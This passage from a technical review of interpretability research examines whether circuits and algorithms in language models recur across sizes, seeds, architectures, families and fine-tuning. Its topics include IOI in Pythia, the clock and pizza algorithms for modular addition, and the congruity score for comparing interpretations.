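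To find out whether the algorithm also changed, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the IOI circuit at the end of training. It has the same three steps as in GPT-2 small: detecting the repeated name, steering the name movers away from it, and copying the other name. In the last step, copy-suppression heads also lower the logit of the repeated name.

They then measured how much of each step the heads with the matching role account for:

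share = (effect of ablating those heads) / (effect of ablating all heads that could influence the same target)

Each share is a ratio of two effects, both measured as changes in the logit difference. For the second step, it is the effect of cutting the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers, divided by the effect of cutting the input from every earlier head. Tigges and colleagues computed the shares for models from 160M to 2.8B, at every checkpoint after the circuit had formed in the smallest model and at about a third of the checkpoints in the others. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They did not shift dramatically, even when individual heads changed roles.

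This is good evidence that the main steps persist, but it doesn't rule out differences. A head counted towards a role only if it scored above 10% on a test for that role and if ablating it lowered the logit difference. Heads that help in some other way fall into the remainder, which at 50% is as large as the explained part, so two models with equal explained shares could differ in the rest. Pythia-160M also lacks the duplicate-token heads that the larger models use. The check covers only IOI. For the other three tasks, Tigges and colleagues compared timing, components and circuit size, but did not track an algorithm through training.

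The correlation between model size and the average number of components in a circuit was 0.9 for the task about years, 0.72 for IOI and for verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. Pythia has only six sizes in this range, so the lower correlations could be due to chance. Circuits in larger models were also more stable, with more overlap in components from one checkpoint to the next and fewer sudden changes than in the 70M and 160M models. If that holds in general, the smallest models are the least reliable guide to which components matter, although they take the least compute to study.

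Tigges and colleagues note that all their models share an architecture and a training setup, and that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. A like-for-like comparison also needs a task that the small model can already do, so the evidence for recurrence comes from easy tasks. A small substitute would be most useful for abilities that appear only in large models, but small models have no circuits for those abilities to compare.

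### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied an ability of this kind in Chinchilla, a 2022 language model from DeepMind with 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in which the model has to give the letter of the right answer. Only the largest of three Chinchilla models could do this:

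| Model | Accuracy when choosing the letter | Accuracy when scored on the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The 7B model has some of the knowledge needed but can't use it to choose the letter of the correct answer. It also fails on artificial questions that need no knowledge and only require picking the option that matches a given word. The study therefore tests whether the methods work on a larger model, but it can't show whether a small model's circuit recurs there.

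The methods worked fairly well. Because the residual stream is a sum, Lieberum and colleagues could calculate what each component contributed directly to the logits of A, B, C and D. Of the model's 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, 45 components accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. Patching in all 45 from a question with a different answer recovered most of the model's accuracy on that other question. The researchers then sorted the heads into rough groups by their attention patterns. The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it.

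The correct-letter heads get their information in a way that resembles the IOI circuit. Earlier heads attend to the text of the right answer, and their output enters the correct-letter heads' queries, much as S-inhibition heads influence name movers. Lieberum and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about the circuit and did not validate every link. They also had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effect on the answer had a much smaller total effect. They suspected that backup behaviour, already known from GPT-2 small, was distorting some of the patching results.

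It was harder to explain what the correct-letter heads respond to. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the varying part of the queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting the heads' performance on normal questions. In one head, the keys for the four letters lie at the corners of a tetrahedron in this space, and the query points towards the corner for the right answer. They guessed that each corner stands for a place in a list, such as "second item", whatever label the item has. If so, the same three dimensions should work for other labels.

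The compressed heads still worked after some changes to the prompt, but not after others. Different punctuation between options or a missing introductory line made no significant difference. With random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D, the heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, the model did poorly and the heads seemed not to contribute. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the heads combine a general feature for position in a list with something specific to the usual letters. A short program that picks the Nth item describes the heads approximately, but it would not predict what they do with labels such as 1, 2, C, D.

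Among these studies, Pythia-2.8B is the largest model in which researchers traced the same task circuit as in a smaller model from its family, in work from 2024. Chinchilla has 25 times as many parameters, but it doesn't extend this like-for-like evidence. If matching behaviour in individual heads is enough, the largest model has 13 billion parameters, in work from 2022. That may still be much smaller than frontier models, which Olsson and colleagues put at billions or trillions of parameters.

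### Attention design and the Qwen2.5 models

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied circuits in larger models in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, cites them as finding that such circuits are denser and harder to isolate. This doesn't rule out recurrence, since a circuit can spread over more heads and still carry out the same steps. Venkatesh argues that the design of the attention layers matters more than model size.

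Grouped-query attention saves memory when the model runs by having several query heads share one set of keys and values. In standard multi-head attention, which Pythia uses, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 2024 model from Alibaba, uses grouped-query attention with 12 query heads and two sets of keys and values per layer, so six heads share each set.

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on IOI, induction (using repeated random tokens) and recall of facts such as the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh counted how many heads had to be ablated, starting with the most damaging, to remove 80% of the model's performance. Venkatesh tested fact recall twice, once with the facts each model knew and once with only the facts that all models in the family knew.

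| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The Qwen2.5 counts are lower in every column and barely depend on size. But the two families' counts use different units. An ablation in Pythia disables one head, while ablating a shared set of values in Qwen2.5-1.5B disables a group of six heads, which is half the layer. Consistent with this, the five heads with the highest IOI scores in each Qwen2.5 model all belong to one group. Some of the gap between the families must come from this difference in units. The families also differ in training data, tokenizer and recipe, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models trained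 with and without grouped-query attention could isolate the cause.

The more important result for reuse is that the key attention heads in Qwen2.5 are in different layers in the smallest model than in larger ones. Ablating the heads in layer 0, the first layer, reduced accuracy on facts by 36% in the 0.5B model, 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. The most important head for facts was in layer 4 of the smallest model and in layer 0 of the other two. For IOI, the location of the top head changed from layer 23, the last layer of the smallest model, to layer 0. Venkatesh calls this change a phase transition between 0.5B and 1.5B. Pythia has no similar change on IOI. Its top head is in layer 8 of 12, layer 12 of 24 and layer 16 of 32, always between half and two thirds of the way through.

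The Qwen2.5 result may not show two circuits moving. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 0.6 ranks highest for both IOI and factual recall, which have little in common. The first layer supplies input to every later layer, so removing half its attention may damage the model in general. Venkatesh ablated heads in other layers as controls, which shows that the location matters, but not that the damage is specific to the task. Measuring the effect of the same ablation on unrelated text would help separate the two explanations. The paper is also inconsistent about how many ablations it takes to break factual recall in the smallest model, with one given in the results table and eight in the text. Because the paper tests only three sizes, its conclusion about how the circuits move with scale depends heavily on that model.

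Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, which predicted repeated random tokens worse than chance. This conflicts with earlier work by Tigges and colleagues, who found that the same model's IOI circuit uses induction heads. One head in Venkatesh's data does attend as an induction head should, so the disagreement may come from the test, which required the whole model to copy random tokens successfully.

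If the change in Qwen2.5 is real, the 1.5B model could stand in for the 7B model on these tasks, but the 0.5B model would point to the wrong layers. The ablation counts don't show whether the algorithm also changes, because Venkatesh did not trace the steps between heads as Tigges and colleagues did for Pythia. That analysis would be worth doing on a family with grouped-query attention. The circuit-level evidence for recurrence comes from GPT-2 and Pythia, which use the standard attention design, while most deployed frontier models, according to Venkatesh, use grouped-query attention or something like it.

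## Do differently trained models learn the same mechanism?

A mechanism that recurs at every size of Pythia might still be specific to that family. To reuse an interpretation more widely, we need to know how well it holds when something other than size changes, such as the random starting weights, architecture, training data, or fine-tuning.

### Random starting weights

Two training runs with the same architecture and data still differ if they start from different random weights. A number called the seed determines those weights. Pythia's developers released models trained from nine extra seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and Trott used them to study heads that attend to the previous token. He chose these heads because they are simple and useful to almost any language model, so findings that did not generalize for them would be unlikely to generalize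 elsewhere.

At 16 points in training, Trott ran each model on ten English stories of about 1,000 words and scored every head by its average attention to the previous token:

R = (1 / (n − 1)) × sum of A(i, i − 1) for i from 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A(i, i − 1) is the attention weight from token i to the token before it.

In all four model sizes, the highest-scoring head emerged at around training step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the top score across all the runs. The average correlation between score curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for two different sizes. In larger models, these heads emerged slightly earlier, and their scores rose more steeply and reached higher values. The correlations make the match look a little better than it is, because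 any two curves that rise once and then level off will correlate strongly.

The heads' positions varied more. In the 14M model, they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across sizes, scores tended only weakly to peak in the middle layers. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not ablate them, so his results do not show that the heads contribute to the models' predictions in the same way.

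### Addition on a clock face

To test whether architecture changes the algorithm a network learns, researchers have mostly used networks small enough to explain in full. The standard task is modular addition, in which a network receives two numbers a and b and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by n. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3.

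Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that a small transformer learns for this task. It places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. With n = 12, each step is 30°, so 7 sits at 210° and 8 at 240°. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine:

7 → (−0.87, −0.50)  
8 → (−0.50, −0.87)

It then combines them with two identities from trigonometry:

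cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0  
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is the position of 3. The attention and MLP layers compute this point, according to *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), and the output weights then score every possible answer. An answer's score is the cosine of the angle between its position and the computed point. The right answer, 3, scores 1, only slightly more than its neighbours 2 and 4, which score 0.87.

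The network increases this lead by repeating the calculation at several frequencies, which are multiples of the basic angle. At frequency 5, each step is 150° instead of 30°, and the answers 2 and 4 each score −0.87. Adding the scores from frequencies 1 and 5 gives the answer 3 a total of 2, while the highest-scoring wrong answers, 1 and 5, each get 1. Nanda and colleagues' networks used between three and eight frequencies.

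### The pizza algorithm

This "clock" algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do because its weights depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) built versions of the transformer that ranged from ordinary attention to constant attention, which can only add the two vectors. They reported that varying attention in this way could lead the model to learn a different algorithm.

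For 7 and 8, adding the vectors gives (−1.37, −1.37), which points to 225°, halfway between the two numbers. Doubling that angle gives 450°, or 90°, which is again the position of 3. The halfway point between 1 and 2 is 45°, which also doubles to 90°. The vector sums of all pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre. Plotting the sums for every pair gives a disc with a slice for each answer, like a pizza.

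The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock algorithm lacks. If two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their vectors cancel out. Both 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 give (0, 0), although the answers are 10 and 0, so the network must rely on other frequencies to tell such pairs apart. Its logits therefore depend on the distance between a and b. Zhong and colleagues used this contrast to define two scores for telling the algorithms apart:

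- Distance irrelevance is high if the logit of the right answer hardly depends on a − b, as in a clock.
- Gradient symmetricity is high if small changes to the two input vectors affect the logits in the same way, as in a pizza.

They also found networks that seemed to contain both circuits. Their result became a prominent counterexample to the universality hypothesis because a small change in architecture, with the same data, had apparently changed the algorithm.

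### Are the clock and the pizza the same?

Two papers from one research group have since disputed this. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In all of them, nearly every neuron in the first layer received an input of the form

cos(2πfa/n + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/n + φ₂)

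where f is a frequency and φ₁ and φ₂ are fixed shifts. This expression adds a function of a to a function of b and never multiplies the two, which conflicts with Nanda and colleagues' account of these neurons.

McCracken and colleagues describe what all the networks do as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits one modular sum into several smaller ones. On the 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3, so the answer is 0, 3, 6 or 9. It leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so the answer must also be 3, 7 or 11, and only 3 is on both lists. The networks do something similar with looser groups of nearby numbers, one grouping per frequency, which also works when n is prime and can't be split into factors. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of n, and it did in clocks, pizzas and MLPs. McCracken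 and colleagues see the clock and the pizza as two implementations of one algorithm, much as programmers can write a standard graph search with different data structures.

In the later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the two architectures do not learn different circuits. They take all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency and look at the shape their joint inputs trace out over every pair (a, b). They count two networks as the same if these shapes are equivalent in geometry and topology, where topology covers properties such as the number of holes.

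Given the formula for the neurons and some assumptions about how the shifts φ₁ and φ₂ vary, the paper proves that only two shapes are possible, neither of which is the clock's single circle. If the shifts are always equal, the shape is the pizza's disc. If they vary independently, it is a torus (the surface of a doughnut), where a and b each have their own circle.

The experiments support this. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one "clock" network and one "pizza" network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and found the same disc in both, with two dimensions capturing over 99% of the variance. The clock network also responded most strongly when a was close to b, which had been thought to distinguish pizzas from clocks. They then trained hundreds of networks with n = 59 and compared where on the grid of input pairs the neurons responded most. The two kinds of transformer were only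 about 0.02 to 0.03 apart by a standard measure of distance between distributions. An MLP that received a and b as separate vectors was 0.17 to 0.29 away from the other architectures.

For the networks the group examined, this largely rules out the clock account's claim that ordinary attention does most of the angle addition before the MLP. The two kinds of transformer still differ by 0.78 on gradient symmetricity, which is a very strong difference on Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own scale, although every other pair of architectures is further apart. A few first-layer neurons in the transformers with ordinary attention also respond to a + b directly, as a clock's would. In deeper transformers, such neurons appear after the first layer. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, an abstract by the same group, accordingly describes both architectures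 as containing both motifs.

The MLP that receives separate vectors is a harder case because it learns the torus. A torus and a disc have different numbers of holes, so they are not equivalent by the paper's own test. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this network as an example of universality, because the disc is a linear projection of the torus and all the networks then map their shape to a circle of answers. But modular addition is itself a map from two points on a circle to a third, so any network that places its inputs on a circle and answers correctly must compute that map, whatever its mechanism.

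The general approach does extend beyond these architectures. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, trained to add numbers shown as pictures. This model also encodes the numbers as periodic features and combines them in a way that matches the trigonometric identities.

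### Other groups

A similar dispute concerns a wider class of tasks. Modular addition is one example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. Shuffles of a pack of cards also form a group, since one shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use one algorithm for every group. The algorithm represents each element as a linear operation, such as a rotation, and combines two elements by carrying out their operations in turn. The clock algorithm would be a special case.

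Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, then analysed networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found a different algorithm. It relies on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group, such as all the shuffles that leave the ace of spades on top. McCracken and colleagues think this refutes the 2023 claim. They suggest that a looser notion of coset could cover both permutations and modular addition, but offer this as a conjecture because they did not test the many groups between these extremes.

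### Different model families

Comparing model families shows which ones a finding holds for, but seldom why it fails in the others, because the families differ in several ways at once. Three studies from 2026 made such comparisons.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for the head types of the IOI circuit in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which all use about a billion parameters per token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it activates only some of its 7 billion parameters for each token. For each head type, Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, ablated them together, and recorded how often the model still ranked the right name above every other token. The table gives the change in this rate in percentage points.

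| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head matters most in each model. As a control, Xu ablated ten random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers. For name movers and S-inhibition heads, the average change in accuracy from these controls ranged from −11 to +3 points, so most of the large effects in those two rows are specific to the selected heads. The result for OLMo's name movers is less clear, because ablating the random sets lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

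Xu ran the same comparison on three more tasks: completing a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. No two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same most important type of head with a similar effect. For example, ablating the heads that seemed to compare years lowered Pythia's performance by 69 points but OLMo's by only 1.

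For IOI, however, the models look more alike when measured by logit difference. Ablating S-inhibition heads in OLMoE hardly affected accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads matter in all three models. Pythia's name movers are also more important than the table suggests. Ablating the S-inhibition heads alone lowered accuracy by 33 points. Ablating both sets of heads together lowered it by 53 points and left the wrong name with a higher logit than the right one. When Xu ablated the name movers alone, backup heads may have hidden their effect, as they did in GPT-2 small.

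In one of Xu's baseline results, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found 99.3% with very similar sentences. Until someone explains this gap, the study's other results deserve some caution.

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) compared six models and found that the mechanism was similar within a family and different outside it. The prompts had the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and every model got at least 98% of them right. In Qwen2.5-3B, activation patching pointed to heads 24.5 and 24.7. The main directions of variation in the residual stream separated true comparisons from false ones only after layer 24. Pushing either head's output along the separating direction shifted the answer and often reversed it.

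The three other Qwen models showed the same pattern, with one or two key heads each. These heads were in layers 17 to 24, all between 61% and 67% of the way through their models. In Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over more components. These two are also the only models in the study labelled as instruction-tuned (trained further to follow instructions), so fine-tuning could explain some of the difference between families.

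*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two models trained on code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs. For each construct, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote 50 varied prompts and kept the MLP neurons that were active on all of them. A second set of prompts used the same keyword outside its normal role, for instance in a comment. The share of the construct's neurons that stayed inactive on the second set measures how much of the model's response is specific to the construct rather than the keyword.

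The constructs ranked similarly by this share in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the share peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and in layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. Wilam also counted the neurons that equivalent constructs in Python and Rust have in common. The ranking was again similar in both models, but the overlap was 1.94 times as large in DeepSeek as in Qwen. Some of that gap may arise because the method uses the same fixed activation threshold for both models, even if one model's activations are generally larger. The similar rankings are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because Wilam attributes a construct's share largely to how ambiguous its keyword is, which is a property of the programming language that both models have to learn.

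### Before and after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model starts from another model's trained weights, so it is more likely to keep the same circuits. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested this with entity tracking, the task of remembering which object is in which box. They compared Llama-7B with versions of it fine-tuned on other material, including arithmetic, and found that largely the same circuit did the task in all of them, by tracking the position of the correct item in the text. When run inside the fine-tuned models, the original model's circuit did better than the full original model.

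Because these models have the same components in the same places, Prakash and colleagues could also patch activations from a fine-tuned model into the original. They found that fine-tuning had kept the same mechanism but made it more accurate, mostly by improving how it handles position information.

Llama-7B could already do this task reasonably well, so fine-tuning could build on an existing ability. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu et al., 2025) instead examined mathematical tasks on which fine-tuning produced large gains. The circuits contained mostly the same components before and after fine-tuning, but the connections between them changed considerably. Comparing only the components would therefore suggest that the old explanation still holds, even though information may flow between them differently. Interpretations of a base model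 seem safest to reuse for abilities the model had before fine-tuning.

### Different models or different descriptions?

Some apparent differences between mechanisms come from how researchers analyze them. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use all frequencies instead of a few, which suggested an algorithm unlike the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to measuring frequencies with the numbers in numerical order, which suits addition. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one well-chosen number, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network uses only a few frequencies, and its algorithm is again addition on a clock.

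Part of the disagreement over the clock and pizza algorithms depends on whether one compares individual neurons, the shapes they form together, or the overall map from inputs to answers. Part of the difference between OLMoE and the other models on IOI also depends on the metric, since it shrinks when measured by logit difference instead of accuracy.

Other differences are harder to attribute to how the mechanism is described. The gap of 12 or 13 layers between Qwen and DeepSeek is a difference between the models themselves, unless it comes from the activation threshold. So is the fact that some heads are necessary for comparing years in Pythia but not in OLMo. These differences mean that a layer number or a list of heads can't be carried over from one family to another, but two implementations of the same algorithm could differ in all these ways. To find out whether the algorithm differs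 too, researchers would have to test one stated algorithm in each model. They have come close to doing this for modular addition, but so far they have compared families of language models by their components.

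## How can one test for a shared algorithm without interpreting either model?

Testing whether several models use a particular algorithm requires someone to describe the algorithm first, which is the slow part of the work. Sun and Toneva designed their congruity score to avoid this step. It estimates whether two models that do the same task share an interpretation, without anyone having to describe that interpretation.

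Sun and Toneva's definition of equivalence compares two sets of implementations, which researchers can sample but can't list in full. Altering a component that plays no part in the task should leave a model's interpretation unchanged, so each variant made this way is another implementation of the same interpretation. If two models share an interpretation, all their variants belong to one set, so a variant of the first model should be about as close to variants of the second as to other variants of the first.

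### How the score works

Each trial has four steps:

1. Make two variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task.
2. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their hidden states.
3. Check whether the two variants of model 1 are at least as close to each other as one of them is to a variant of model 2.
4. Repeat the check with the two models' roles swapped.

Let p₁ be the share of trials in which model 1's variants pass this check, and p₂ the share in which model 2's variants do. Then

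congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

If nothing distinguishes the two models' variants, each check passes about half the time and the score is close to 1. If the variants form two separate clusters, both checks always pass and the score is 0.

Two variants are close if a linear map can turn the hidden states of each into those of the other:

d(R₁, R₂) = max( min over A of ‖A·H₁ − H₂‖, min over B of ‖H₁ − B·H₂‖ )

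Here H₁ and H₂ are the variants' hidden states, joined across layers, and A and B can be any linear maps that don't lengthen a vector. Taking the worse of the two directions accounts for cases where one representation contains more than the other. For example, if one variant stores both names in an IOI sentence and another stores only the answer, a linear map can get from the first to the second by dropping a name, but no map can recover that name from the second. Without the limit on A and B, a linear map fitted on only a few hundred inputs could reproduce almost any target exactly, because joined hidden states have thousands of coordinates.

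As an invented example, suppose we run ten trials on each of three pairs of models.

| Trials in which model 1's variants are closer | Trials in which model 2's variants are closer | p₁ + p₂ | Congruity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |

The last pair gets a perfect score even though the two models' variants are easy to tell apart. Sun and Toneva don't discuss this case, but it follows from the formula. For example, model 1's variants could all sit near the centre of an equilateral triangle and model 2's at its corners, which are 1 unit from the centre and √3 ≈ 1.73 units from each other. Any two variants of model 1 are then closer to each other than to a corner, so p₁ = 1. Two variants of model 2 at different corners are further from each other than from the centre, so p₂ = 0. The Hausdorff distance between the two sets is about 1, but the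 congruity score is the same as for identical sets.

In a space with many dimensions, two random points at a distance of 1 from a centre are nearly always about 1.41 apart, so a widely spread set can easily surround a tight one. This could plausibly happen when comparing a small model with a large one, if the large model has more unimportant components to alter and its variants therefore differ more. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would reveal such cases.

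### Transformers with known algorithms

To check whether the score tracks interpretations, researchers need models whose algorithms are known. They are still trying to discover the algorithms that ordinary language models run, but they can choose an algorithm first and build a transformer that runs it.

RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes this possible because its operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Select and aggregate operations choose which positions to read from and average the values there, as an attention head does. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that translates RASP programs into transformer weights.

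One of their programs sorts a list of distinct numbers. Given 3, 1, 2, an attention layer and an MLP count how many numbers in the list are smaller than each one, which gives 2, 0, 1. Those counts are the numbers' places in the sorted list, starting from zero. A second attention layer moves each number to its place, giving 1, 2, 3. Researchers can test an interpretability method on this model by comparing the method's answer with the program. They have used RASP and Tracr this way to validate methods for finding circuits, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024).

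However, compiled transformers are very different from trained ones. Tracr gives every intermediate value its own directions in the residual stream, while trained networks are believed to pack many features into shared directions. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) adds that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero. A method could therefore work well on a compiled model and fail on a trained one.

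Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to follow the same programs. They started from interchange intervention training, a method by Geiger and colleagues that turns the swaps used to test causal abstraction into a training signal. It swaps a variable's value in the compiled model, swaps the matching component's activation in the new model, and penalises any difference between their outputs. But it never swaps the activations of components that match no variable, so it doesn't stop them from affecting the output. Gupta and colleagues describe a network for computing 3x + 2 that always gives the right answer and passes every swap test, even though such components affect its output.

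Gupta and colleagues' stricter version adds a penalty whenever swapping the activation of an unmatched component changes the output. They trained their 16 main models until these swaps never changed the output on validation data and all the matched swaps had the intended effect. The resulting collection, InterpBench, has 85 models that run compiled programs and one that implements a simplified IOI circuit with duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-mover steps. These models also behave more naturally than compiled ones. When Gupta and colleagues ablated the components that a circuit search had rejected, the InterpBench models' accuracy tracked that of ordinarily trained models more closely than the compiled models' did.

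### Calibration on six known algorithms

Sun and Toneva used these tools to test congruity on permutation detection. The task is to determine whether a list of ten numbers between 1 and 10 contains each number exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that begin by sorting the list and two that look for duplicates.

One of the sorting algorithms puts the list in descending order, adds each number's position to it, and checks whether the sums are equal. With three numbers, 3, 1, 2 becomes 3, 2, 1, and adding 0, 1, 2 gives 3, 3, 3, so the list is a permutation. The list 1, 2, 2 gives 2, 3, 3, so it is not a permutation. One of the other two algorithms replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks for repeats. It turns 3, 1, 2 into 2, 0, 1, which has no repeats, and 1, 2, 2 into 0, 1, 1, which repeats 1.

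Sun and Toneva used the strict training method to produce 100 implementations of each algorithm, with two to six layers, two to eight attention heads and 32 to 2,048 dimensions. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers alone would hardly distinguish them.

Congruity was high between implementations of the same algorithm and low between implementations of different ones. It was also higher between related algorithms, averaging 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between those four and the other two. If the 0.43 includes each sorting algorithm's comparison with itself, and those four scores are close to 1, the average for two different sorting algorithms is about 0.24.

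This is good evidence that the score can distinguish algorithms that give the same answers, even when the networks differ greatly in size. It also means that an intermediate score is hard to interpret, because two algorithms that share only their first step can have a congruity well above zero but would be a poor basis for a reduction.

The calibration tests the scoring formula but not the whole method. Its variants are separately trained networks with different weights and architectures. Sun and Toneva have no such collection for a pretrained language model, so they use altered copies of a single network.

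### GPT-2 and Pythia on the IOI task

Sun and Toneva next applied congruity to GPT-2 and Pythia models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters. They made ten variants of each model by patching attention heads outside the IOI circuit. For example, on a sentence in which John gives something to Mary, they replaced these heads' outputs with the ones the heads would produce if the two names were exchanged. They then compared the variants' representations on 200 IOI sentences.

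Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This grouping held across a large range of model sizes and matches the earlier circuit analyses, which found a different circuit in each family. Sun and Toneva therefore conclude that interpreting Pythia-160M would be enough to interpret Pythia-2.8B on IOI.

Two pairs of models did not fit the pattern. Pythia-160M was unusually congruent with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that the name-mover heads may have subtly similar representations, but they call the result unclear. Similar size doesn't explain it, because the models in each pair differ in depth. Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small have 12 layers, while Pythia-410M and GPT-2 medium have 24.

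The low scores between families could also come from differences between GPT-2 and Pythia in training data, tokenizer or position encoding, any of which could make their representations differ on every task. Ruling this out would require comparing two models from one family that do a task differently, or models from two families that do it the same way. The permutation experiment included comparisons of the first kind, but only between small networks trained for the purpose.

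Whether the two families use different algorithms depends on how much detail the description of an algorithm includes. Tigges and colleagues describe Pythia's IOI circuit with the same three steps as GPT-2 small's. At that level the families share an interpretation, so a score of 0.13 would be wrong. The score is correct only if the intended level is fine enough to include differences such as which heads suppress the repeated name.

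A within-family score as high as 0.92 requires p₁ and p₂ to sum to 0.92 or 1.08, so at least one of the checks must have failed often. One might expect lower scores, because two variants of one model have the same weights and differ only in what the patching changed. If that made them closer to each other than to a model of another size, p₁ and p₂ would both move towards 1 and the score towards 0. The combined score can't distinguish an even split from the lopsided pattern in the triangle example, since either could produce 0.92.

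### What the theory guarantees

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that relate representations to interpretive equivalence. They describe representation similarity as both necessary and sufficient for it. The bounds use these quantities:

- d_interp is the Hausdorff distance between the two interpretations' sets of implementations.
- κ₁ and κ₂ are the interpretations' compressions, that is, the diameters of those sets.
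- d_repr is the distance between the two models' representations, as defined above.
- δ₁ and δ₂ limit the error when a linear map converts each model's hidden states into its output, or its output back into hidden states.
- Δ limits the difference between the two models' outputs on the task.
- ω limits how much the representations miss of what the distance between circuits measures.
- Lip(ρ₁) is the largest factor by which a change in model 1's circuit can be magnified in its representations.

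The upper bound is

d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d_repr + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

Two interpretations must be close if the models' representations are similar and each interpretation allows only circuits that are much alike. The bound never falls below κ₁ + κ₂, however similar the representations are, and this is a serious limit for large models. Sun and Toneva note that even the larger networks in their permutation experiment may have many mechanisms outside the core algorithm, which leads to substantial compression.

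The lower bound applies in the other direction. If two interpretations are equivalent to within ε, then

ε ≥ (d_repr − (δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ)) / (Lip(ρ₁) + 1)

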